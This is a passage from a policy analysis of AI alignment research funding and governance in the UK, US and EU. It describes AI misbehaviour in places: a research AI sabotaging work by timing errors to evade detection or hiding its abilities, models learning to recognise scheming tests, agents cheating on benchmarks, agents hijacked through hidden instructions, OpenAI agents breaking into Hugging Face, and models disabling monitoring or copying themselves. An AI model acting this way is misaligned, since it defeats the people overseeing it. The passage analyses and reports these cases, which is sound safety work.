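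The judge hears only some of the arguments. The debaters break a claim into smaller claims, choose one to dispute, and repeat this until they reach something a person can check. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, in which a single game between strong players is evidence of who is better, even though the players try only a tiny fraction of the possible moves.

The sketch covers a slightly superhuman AI system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the work by faking results. The system runs in a data centre with no outside connection. After perhaps 12 hours it sends out a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. To argue that this is safe, the company has to defend four claims.

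| Claim | How the company would support it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to debate well | Its performance has stopped improving, and it is not holding back its best arguments | Nobody has a reliable way to show that it is not holding back |
| A system that debates well gives correct answers nearly every time | A proof about the rules of the debate, plus tests of the human judges | False arguments that are too complicated to refute, and mistakes that judges share |
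| The system stays as accurate in use as it was in training | The company keeps training it through debate while using it | Retraining comes too late if a single error could be disastrous |
| The remaining errors cannot cause a disaster | Isolation, regular resets and an estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Subtle sabotage spread over many runs |

A low error rate supports the fourth claim less than it seems to. Suppose the system takes 500 actions between resets and gets one in 1,000 wrong, and that sabotage requires five wrong actions. If the errors are random, about one run in 6,000 will contain five or more. But a system that could choose when to fail might make five errors in every tenth run and none in the others. Its average error rate would be the same, but it would make enough errors for sabotage about 600 times as often.

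The team focused on honesty partly because a deceptive system could hide other dangers, while people could ask an honest one whether a plan would do harm. It also thought honesty was more tractable than other parts of alignment. Tractability is a sensible reason to start with a problem, but choosing on that basis is close to the habit the team had criticised in other researchers.

### A lie with a million parts

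The second claim fails if a dishonest debater can win. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described one way this could happen in 2020, after experiments with human debaters, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a debater supports a false conclusion with ten smaller claims, supports each of those with ten more, and continues for six levels. The full argument rests on a million claims at the bottom, and only one of them is false. An honest opponent who knows where the flaw is can lead the judge to it in six choices. An opponent who knows only that there must be a flaw somewhere has to guess at each level, and the chance of finding it is

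(1/10)⁶ = 1 in 1,000,000.

The dishonest debater has to write out only the 60 claims along the path the debaters follow, not the whole argument. Adding another level requires ten more claims and makes the flaw ten times harder to find.

In a newer version, called prover-estimator debate, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One system, the prover, offers the smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. If the estimator gives each of the ten top-level claims a 90 percent chance of being true, and they are independent, the conclusion has only a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰). A prover that can't locate the flaw in its argument will struggle to show that any one estimate is wrong. Buhl and colleagues were optimistic that this solves the problem, but they still listed it as an open question.

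The same doubts can also defeat an honest argument. If a true conclusion depends on a million separate steps, a one-in-a-million doubt about each lowers its estimated probability to 37 percent. The method therefore works only on questions where small errors in the estimates don't change the answer, a property called stability. On other questions, the debate returns no answer, which is safe but not very useful. The sketch leaves a blank space for evidence that an AI researcher's questions are mostly stable.

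Another gap became a question for complexity theorists, who study how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The proof that a good enough estimator exists relies on an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. For a problem with 60 items, work that doubles with each added item takes about a billion billion steps, while work that grows with the cube of the number of items takes 216,000. A good estimator could therefore exist in theory even if no realistic training would ever produce one.

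The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory*, one of the fund's lists of questions, asks theorists to prove that exponential time is necessary or find a counterexample. It also asks which natural assumptions would allow a faster algorithm. A theorist can work on this without having trained a model or formed a view on whether AI is dangerous. Either answer would be useful, because if theorists proved that no faster algorithm exists, the team would know to change the rules of the debate or use it on fewer kinds of question.

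Some gaps are harder to delegate to outside researchers. Buhl and colleagues expect that getting good judgements from people will be among the hardest parts of the whole case, because judges share biases that a clever debater could exploit. The team wants cognitive scientists to work on this and has proposed experiments with human judges, but it cannot state the problem as precisely as a conjecture. The method could therefore fill the mathematical gaps first because they are easier to advertise. Paid human help may soon matter least for those gaps, since general-purpose AI models have become very good at finding proofs.

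### What safety engineers object to

Alignment researchers often justify using safety cases for AI by citing industries that already rely on them, such as Britain's nuclear industry, which has used them since 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that these researchers have adopted the name but not most of the practice. Engineers in those industries begin a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. They list what could go wrong, reduce each danger, and record what danger remains and who accepted it. An aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, not because its test flights succeeded. The three York researchers argue that alignment safety cases mostly try to show, at the point of release, that testing has found nothing alarming. They warn that a case written at the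 end can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision someone has already made.

This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, because the sketch's main evidence is about how a developer trains the system, and that training continues while the system is in use. It applies more strongly to the sketch's account of what could go wrong, because Buhl and colleagues name three dangers (sabotaged research, malicious code and the system's escape from the data centre) but work through only the first.

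They also begin with a technique and ask what would have to be true for it to work, whereas a safety engineer begins with the dangers and so arrives at different research questions. Feakins and colleagues want developers to consider, for example, whether to build a more capable type of model if its reasoning would be harder to read, and who in the company should decide how much risk to accept. A sketch that takes the model and the company as given will produce few questions like these. If the team had started from a list of dangers, its fund might have asked for fewer theorems and more research on how companies make decisions.

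In the team's defence, it uses its sketches to find missing research rather than to get a system approved. Buhl and colleagues say that their argument "is not strong with current techniques", but a sketch that no regulator should accept can still be a good source of research questions.

Ordinary safety engineering also relies on the product not recognising when it is being tested. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research as an example of reducing a danger. In that work, a training method cut scheming by AI models from over 10 percent to under 1 percent, but the same drop could occur if the models had merely learned to recognise the tests. Feakins and colleagues concede that many of their field's quantitative methods may not work on general-purpose AI. They are persuasive about what the sketches leave out, but they don't have a substitute for the proofs the team is looking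 for.

### Eight hundred applications for 60 grants

The fund opened with £15 million (about $20 million), according to *The Alignment Project*, the UK government's call for applications. That was a lot for the field. The AI news site Transformer calculated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had given around $12 million to technical alignment projects the year before.

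In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. The winners were based in eight countries. By then, new backers had raised the total funding to £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project.

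Applications had to show that the project was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and that the team could deliver it. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, asked for "clear, tangible outputs" and told applicants to consider what industry or regulators needed. Those requirements favour work that someone can use soon. However, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), also from the institute, said the selection board would not prefer immediate results to long-term ones.

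Institute staff read the short initial applications and then spent several weeks helping the shortlisted teams improve their proposals. They took no part in the final assessment, in which an independent panel made recommendations and a selection board decided. This partly answers Weinberg's complaint that experts act as both judge and plaintiff, though the staff still had a great deal of influence over which proposals the panel saw and what was in them.

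The terms suited people who were ready to start. The UK AI Security Institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, compared with six to 24 months for projects in general. It paid monthly in arrears, after researchers had reported on their milestones, and would not pay for training. One applicant at a webinar pointed out that starting within two weeks of a decision left no time to recruit anyone.

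A mathematician who has never thought about alignment could spend the first four months learning the problem, and nobody can promise a proof by a given date. Myers found that even small changes of topic are expensive in biomedicine. The team tried to reduce that cost by writing its questions in language other fields already use, but these terms raised it again.

### What the grants paid for

The UK AI Security Institute highlighted three grants to show the range of the first round. One went to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, for a system called Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The developers train the checking part to pursue goals of its own as little as possible. LawZero already existed to build this system, so the grant probably gave it more resources without changing its questions. Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board, whose members,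 the institute says, "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. The rules required assessors to take conflicts of interest into account, and there is no sign that he helped choose the grants.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead the second project. They study how rules and information affect what people do, and they will apply the same tools to AI systems. One of their topics is what a system should remember and what it should forget, which no one can choose for human employees. This looks like the redirection the team wanted, with experts applying their existing methods to a problem that was new to them.

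At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Silverstein had already helped develop one whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict and steer what a model learns. The grant will pay for larger-scale tests, including whether changing one part of the model's architecture speeds up training and improves models. Those results would interest any AI company, but the benefit to alignment depends on steering training towards aligned behaviour, which the project will also examine. Of the three grants, this one comes closest to funding existing research under a new description, though it could also be the most useful.

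### Whether the list favours debate

Of the 34 questions in the complexity theory list, ten are in a section on improving debate, and nine of those mention prover-estimator debate. In The Alignment Project, a post on the forum LessWrong introducing the fund's research areas, the institute's staff admitted that many of the alignment questions concerned debate and similar methods because they and their collaborators had worked on those methods. They said the extra detail on these areas did not mean they mattered more, and that they had deliberately chosen areas the field underrated. Two of the seven advisers, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised the fund for seeking provable guarantees.

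A list like this can still be useful to people who reject the approach behind it. One reader of the team's agenda did not expect debate to work, but was glad that the exercise had produced problems worth solving anyway. A team member agreed that this mattered. The reader also thought the agenda overlooked the possibility that defining some ideas, such as systematic human error, might be as big a problem as alignment itself, in which case a method that starts with a definition could get stuck.

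The fund did not limit applicants to its list. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* also suggested looking at lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The institute's *Learning Theory*, written for a different field, includes the question of how training affects a model's behaviour in new situations, which matters for almost any approach.

None of the three grants is mainly about debate, although LawZero's paired system resembles it. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that aren't mainly about debate either. One uses game theory to constrain groups of AI agents, another uses statistics to judge whether corrective training can be trusted, and a third uses simulated physics data to study how models learn. The fourth tries to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to detect, a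 problem the institute's own testers face. But the institute chose its three examples for their variety, so a better check would compare all 60 grants with the applications it rejected, to see whether people proposing approaches other than debate were rejected more often.

### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund's £27 million. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also back it, alongside philanthropies and government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. The application guidance let each funder score applications "according to their own criteria" but did not specify how much those scores would count. Some funders evidently used their money selectively. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, supported four projects at Canadian universities, each with $165,000 for the first year. A company could in principle have steered its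 share in the same way.

OpenAI and Microsoft had limited opportunity to influence the questions, because the institute announced their support in February 2026, along with the winners, months after its team had published the questions. Anthropic and Amazon had backed the fund from the start, but it is hard to see how either company would benefit from a question about the running time of an estimator. Paying into a shared fund also gives a company less control than making its own grants. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

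The companies' interests are easier to see in the fund's scope. It funds research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Both questions assume that someone will build such systems. The fund accepted policy research that fitted its priorities, but those priorities barely cover, if at all, whether a company should hold back a model or how outsiders could check that it follows its own safety rules. Ministers who want people to adopt AI might have set the same scope without any company money. The companies' influence could matter more in a later round if officials come to depend on their contributions and hesitate to fund research that might embarrass the companies.

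Researchers keep the rights to what they produce, but they must grant the Alignment Project a free licence that it can pass on to others. The companies building AI systems could therefore use work the public helped to pay for. Alignment research does little good unless those companies use it, so this is less objectionable than it would be in most fields.

### No second round in 2026

When the government announced the winners, it said a second round would open that summer. By August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said the fund was closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. The extra £120 million that the institute won in October could pay for four more rounds of the same size, but it also has to fund the institute's other work.

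The gap matters more for people who came from other fields than it does for LawZero. An economist or physicist whose grant runs out after a few months can return to an established subject, as many of the biomedical scientists whom the NIH drew to new topics did when their funding ended. In two or three years, the institute could check whether its questions changed the field by counting how many of the newcomers still work on alignment with funding from other sources.

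## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: a research remit rewritten by a new government

The UK AI Security Institute's alignment research survived when a British minister renamed the institute, and it later grew. The American equivalent went through a bigger upheaval. Fourteen months after the center was created, a president who had campaigned against his predecessor's AI policy took office, and by late 2026 the center had its third official name. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory that scored DARPA's speech recognition tests in the 1980s.

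### What the AI Safety Institute studied

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In 2024 the institute appointed Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind AI debate, as its head of AI safety. That August it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for joint research on "how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks" and how to reduce those risks, according to NIST. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

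National security was already a large part of the institute's work. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced in November 2024 that the institute would chair the TRAINS taskforce, whose first members included the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. They were to test AI models for dangers involving nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military power. A month earlier, Biden had signed a memorandum that gave the institute one of its tasks closest to alignment, testing whether models could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously.

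The institute also had a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) described the consortium's goal as a measurement science "for trustworthy and responsible AI". Members would help apply NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that covers harmful bias as well as security. The institute had no grant programme on the scale of the Alignment Project, so it could influence alignment research mainly through its tests and guidelines.

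### Instructions from the new administration

President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day in office and soon replaced it with one calling for systems free from ideological bias. The institute's survival was in doubt. Fortune (2025) pointed out in February that gutting it would not fit with the views of Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, who had praised NIST's AI expertise at his confirmation hearing. A former senior Commerce Department official told Axios (2025) that avoiding the word "safety" might do no harm in the short term. The official was more worried that the government would lose track of what the most powerful models could do.

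Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the president's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI began to reach NIST's scientists and their public partners that spring, before the institute was renamed. Researchers had mostly used "bias" for systems that treat groups of people differently, such as hiring software that rejects more women, while the administration was concerned about political slant. Both can be measured, but a laboratory that has built tests for the first would have to build new ones for the second.

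The consortium's official description changed too. On its application page, NIST now says members will develop "a measurement science for super intelligence", and omits the words "trustworthy and responsible". When NIST relaunched the consortium in May 2026, it required existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes. A university that disliked the new goals therefore had to sign or leave.

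The institute's name took longer to settle. In late May 2025 the administration planned to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and a draft press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Days later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) dropped "Safety" from the name and called it the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

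In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the standards were voluntary and the institute had no power to regulate anyone. A week earlier, he had told an awards ceremony that companies needed somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He wanted to keep the testing, and seems to have objected mainly to what the word "safety" had come to stand for.

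### The old and new lists

The department gave the centre a new mission in June 2025, and SSTI, a non-profit that follows research policy, published the full text. In July the White House's AI Action Plan gave the centre 17 more tasks, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. They covered security research, national security tests, global competition, measurement, coordination between agencies and voluntary standards.

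| Subject | Institute, to January 2025 | Centre, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, chemical and biological threats | Tests with other federal agencies | Same taskforce, with more agencies |
| Nuclear threats, infrastructure and conventional weapons | Named in the taskforce's scope | Not named in the mission |
| Attackers hijacking AI agents | First experiments | Automated attacks, guidelines and standards |
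| Evaluation methods | For "trustworthy and responsible AI" | To promote AI development and use |
| Malicious behaviour by the AI itself | Tests of autonomous behaviour | Named only for adversaries' systems |
| Bias and misinformation | Covered by NIST's risk framework | NIST told to delete several references |
| Chinese models | No separate task | Tests for security flaws, censorship and propaganda |
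| Competition and adoption | No separate task | Comparing countries and measuring productivity |
| Other countries | A network of safety institutes | Opposing "burdensome" foreign rules and promoting American standards |

Much of the security work continued. The TRAINS taskforce had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The examples in the mission don't include nuclear threats, but work on them may have continued. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, still belongs to the taskforce.

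The clearest deletion was in the risk framework, where the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It also told federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias". A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, said this requirement itself sounded like top-down censorship.

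Some of the research continued because intelligence agencies needed it. One of the consortium's six new task groups, on "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", works with IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. It aims to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. The White House had removed misinformation from general guidance for industry, but the same institute kept studying it for a government user. This research is narrower than studying how misinformation affects the public, and a method that works for trained analysts might not help anyone else.

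For alignment, the most important change was the instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The phrase is still in the mission on the web page for NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. An official could read it as excluding loss of control until somebody had demonstrated it, and by then research on how to prevent it would be late. The White House did ask DARPA to lead research on interpretability and control, but it gave the centre only a supporting role in that work.

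The mission does mention "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but as a danger of using adversaries' systems. A backdoor makes a model behave normally until it meets a particular trigger. Detecting one is hard in much the same way as checking whether a model has learned to behave well only during tests, because the bad behaviour doesn't appear when the model is tested. A reliable detection method could therefore help with alignment, whoever made the model. The centre's listed projects include research on whether backdoor detection is feasible, which is easier to justify by suspicion of China than by concern that American models may be misaligned.

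### What the centre published

The centre's work is a better guide to its priorities. A list of its news on NIST's website has 16 items from between the renaming and November 2026. They are grouped below by main subject.

| Subject | Items |
|---|---|
| Methods for measuring and evaluating AI | 5 |
| Tests of Chinese models | 4 |
| Security and standards for AI agents | 2 |
| Joint work with American developers or the UK institute | 2 |
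| Agreements with other organisations | 2 |
| Preparing for incidents | 1 |

The counts are rough, because some items fit more than one category and the list leaves out some of the centre's work, including its 2026 agreements with AI companies. Still, the largest group concerns measurement, the traditional work of a standards laboratory, and would have fit the old institute's remit. One publication covers statistical models for analysing test results, and another covers monitoring AI systems after release. None of the 16 summaries mentions alignment.

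Some relevant research appears under other headings, such as a project on securing agents in which staff studied how AI agents cheat on standardised tests. An agent that finds the answer key instead of solving the problem passes the test but defeats its purpose, which is one of the basic failures that alignment researchers study. The centre also has a practical reason to study cheating, because it makes the centre's own measurements wrong. This kind of research is fairly safe from political interference, since anyone who wants to know which country's models are best has to account for cheating.

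The work on hijacked agents also continued across the change of government. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or a document, and an agent that reads them may obey the attacker instead of its user. The institute built an imitation of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and published its first experiments in January 2025. The centre then developed an evolutionary search for attacks, which repeatedly keeps and varies the ones that work best. NIST (2026) told its advisory committee in March that fixed tests often make models look safer than they are against attackers who adapt. The new system measures how much searching it takes to break each model, which is harder to game than a fixed list of attacks.

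In 2026 the centre started a standards initiative for AI agents to help people adopt them with confidence and to let different companies' agents work together. It also asked for evidence on agent security, including how to limit and monitor what a deployed agent can reach, and received about 400 responses. Alignment researchers working on control study the same question for agents that might act against their users without an attacker's involvement. The safeguards overlap, but an agent that knows its own restrictions may find ways around them that an outside attacker would not.

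Unintended behaviour returned to the centre's agenda in 2026 as part of its work on incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people, which covered harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions" as well as attacks. OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, which made this risk demonstrable even on a strict reading of the centre's mission. That autumn, the centre published practices for responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. The timing of the workshop suggests staff were already moving in this direction before the break-in.

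### Testing Chinese models

The centre published evaluations of DeepSeek models in 2025 and 2026, and of two models from Z.ai, another Chinese company, in 2026. In the first evaluation, it found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. American companies were already using such models, so the finding was useful, and DeepSeek was unlikely to publish the comparison itself.

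The UK institute also tested models from both companies for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. It had no instruction to track competition with China, although Kyle had told it to test models wherever they came from. Two institutes under different governments studied the same developers, which is decent evidence that the subject deserved attention. Without its instruction to track that competition, the American centre would probably still have tested some Chinese models, though perhaps fewer and with less publicity.

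The test for propaganda is harder to defend. In the Action Plan, the White House asked for evaluations of Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". "Alignment" here means agreement with a government, which is almost the reverse of what researchers mean by it. A model is faulty if it repeats a government's claims to users who don't expect it. But the only political bias on the centre's list of projects is "foreign political bias", so the centre has no matching task to check whether an American model favours an American politician. The White House chose the problem and part of the measure of success, whereas British ministers have mostly left the measure to their institute's staff.

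The centre may be less preoccupied with China than its published work suggests. Chinese developers release many of their models openly, so staff can test them without permission and publish what they find. American companies give the centre their models before release and waive their terms of service so that staff can try to break the safeguards. Their agreements with the centre provide for sharing the results confidentially. This helps the companies fix faults, but outsiders learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese systems than of American ones.

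The administration also rewrote the agreements with companies. In 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that earlier agreements "have been renegotiated" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Action Plan. The 2024 agreements had covered "safety risks", while the 2026 announcement was about capabilities and "the state of AI security". The announcement does not list the terms that changed. A new secretary could evidently reopen joint research agreements with private companies, even though the companies take part voluntarily.

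### A government's right to change its mind

Voters had some warning of this, since Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to support AI development rooted in "human flourishing". The National (2026) reported that NIST said it needed to change the consortium's name and goals to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan. Weinberg thought society should decide why it pays for one kind of research instead of another, and societies usually replace the people who make such decisions through elections. By that reasoning, it would be hard to justify letting unelected scientists keep studying whatever the last government had asked for.

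Some AI safety advocates supported the new centre. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He argued that the focus on security flaws and on foreign and domestic models showed the administration understood that innovation and security go together. Carson's group had a reason to sound pleased, because it wanted Congress to give the centre more money and authority, but the record on security testing supports his view.

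Carvao (2025) saw a deeper shift, from long-term risks and public accountability towards speed and global competition. Tech Policy Press objected that a centre serving as "industry's primary point of contact" was moving away from the old institute's mission to work with universities and civil society as well. It conceded that these groups had also struggled under Biden to get attention for concerns such as discrimination. These criticisms are stronger on the centre's choice of problems than on its tests. In March 2025, before the renaming, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) had defended the institute partly by arguing that untrustworthy models scare customers away. This commercial argument could appeal to either party, but it gives little support to research on systems nobody sells yet.

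Researchers have a separate complaint, which is that they cannot plan work that outlasts a government. Presidents take office every four years, and at six of the nine inaugurations from 1993 to 2025 the presidency passed to the other party. Suppose each such change brings a new remit. A project of *L* years, for *L* up to four, that starts at a random moment then faces a chance of interruption of

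(L / 4) × (2 / 3).

That is about 8 percent for a six-month evaluation, 33 percent for a two-year study and 67 percent for a four-year programme. A director who wants results has reason to prefer the evaluation, even if the four-year programme would be more valuable and no politician objects to it. Elections can therefore pull research towards near-term questions, as annual progress reports do.

The assumption is too pessimistic for subjects that both parties support. Someone studying hijacked agents in December 2024 could have continued through the whole transition, though someone studying discrimination could not have counted on that. Scientists can reduce the risk by calling their work security or measurement, which may be why some of the research on cheating and unintended actions lasted. But the label affects the research, because security researchers ask who the attacker is, and the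 alignment problems that worry people most don't involve one.

The consortium is the clearest example of the harm an interruption does. Its announcement in May 2026 was the first news of it in some time, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, and NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026", 19 months after the inauguration. FedScoop also noted that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so outsiders can't tell how much useful work stopped. One of the six new task groups restarted earlier work on chemical and biological security, which at least shows that NIST thought that work was worth doing.

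### Putting the centre into law

Congress could make the remit harder to rewrite by setting it in law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft bill dated 16 June, would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The director would have to test systems for threats to national and economic security, evaluate American and adversary models, compare countries' progress and support voluntary standards. The bill would restore radiological and nuclear threats to the remit. It would also restore interpretability, as one of the areas in which the centre would help to develop standards for security and reliability.

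The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual budget laws. Even the full $20 million would be less than a quarter of the UK institute's £66 million budget. The bill would also let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules, which might help the centre compete a little better with AI companies for staff.

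The draft would protect researchers unevenly. A later president could not legally drop the duties it lists, which are close to those the Trump administration chose. Work on alignment would depend on the director, who may take "any other action" needed to measure risks, share information about them or maintain American leadership in AI. A director could start an alignment programme under that clause, but a successor could end it. The director would have to consult AI developers before publishing any standard, but not universities or civil society groups. The section would expire five years after becoming law.

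The draft would probably preserve the imbalance in what outsiders can see. The director could publish evaluations, but would need a company's consent to release information it had supplied. No government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. Companies might refuse to cooperate without these protections, because the centre would have no power to compel them. But under them, a university researcher could learn how an American model failed a test only if its developer agreed.

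### The White House Accord

By the autumn of 2026 the White House was arranging standards directly with companies. On 29 September Trump and six AI developers signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Trump also signed an order that day making "super intelligence" the government's term for AI in general. To comply, NASA retitled an old explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024). The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though its listed duties hardly changed. The order made the vocabulary more confusing for alignment researchers, who have long used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people.

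Trump then formed a task force to carry out the accord, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The companies would then have a large say in how success is measured. They know their systems best, but they would be choosing the tests they have to pass, much as the oceanographers in Weinberg's example judged the case for their own field.

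Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, four months after the signing. That is too little time to begin and finish much new research, so the standards will have to rely on existing methods. They can require a company to have a safety team, but an auditor will still need a way to tell whether the team's methods work.

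The centre is producing some of the guidance auditors would need, but more slowly than the minimum standards are being written. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on measuring uplift, or how much an AI system improves what people can do. The same kind of experiment can show whether office workers finish reports faster or whether a novice gets closer to making a weapon, so the method should be useful to governments with very different priorities. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February, three weeks after the minimum standards are due.

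## The EU AI Act: how a legal duty to test models shapes research

The American companies that are hiring auditors agreed to do so voluntarily. The European Union has legally required companies to test the most advanced AI models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine those that don't. The law provides no money for research, but it sets research questions because companies must produce evidence about their models and so have a reason to pay for research that supplies it.

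### From the Act to the Code

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". Such models are about as capable as the best available and could therefore do harm on a large scale. Regulators presume that a model qualifies if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, its provider (the company that puts it on the market) must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider must also evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, but the legislators did not specify which tests to run.

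Companies can fill that gap by following the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts appointed by the Commission, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting over nine months and took comments from companies and civil society. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it.

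The EU amended the Act in July 2026, after Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amendment postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). It did not postpone the duties on model providers. In December 2026 those duties apply in full, and the Commission can demand documents and access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

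The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

### Following loss of control through the steps

Under the Code, every provider must assess four risks:

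- helping someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack
- enabling large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulating large populations or powerful decision-makers
- loss of control, which the drafters define as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"

Providers must also consider other dangers, such as discrimination and concentration of power, and assess any that their model could cause on a large scale. The drafters list misalignment with human intent among the causes of loss of control. So a company that follows the Code must consider alignment even if nobody has yet demonstrated a disaster, whereas the American centre's instructions favour "demonstrable" risks.

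Suppose a company has trained a model that does AI research with little supervision. The company first writes scenarios in which the model, for example, copies itself to an outside server or disables its monitoring software. It gathers general evidence, such as reports of past incidents, and then tests the model's capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). To test a capability, the company could tell the model to disable the monitoring software and see whether it succeeds. To test a propensity, the company could give the model a task that would be easier with the software off and see whether the model disables it without being told to.

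The company next works out how each scenario could lead to harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company compares the model with risk tiers it has defined itself, and leaves a margin for error. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back, then repeat the assessment.

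Before releasing the model, the company sends the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's behaviour from each relevant test. The report is close to a safety case, so the safety-case sketches that the UK institute's alignment team writes could have a regulatory use.

The tests must be accurate, reproducible and a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The drafters suggest that testers need at least 20 working days for most risks. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the company searches and finds nobody qualified, or the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed. Companies show that a model is no riskier partly through quick benchmarks, on which it must score no higher than the old one. That comparison would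 be misleading if the new model hid its abilities.

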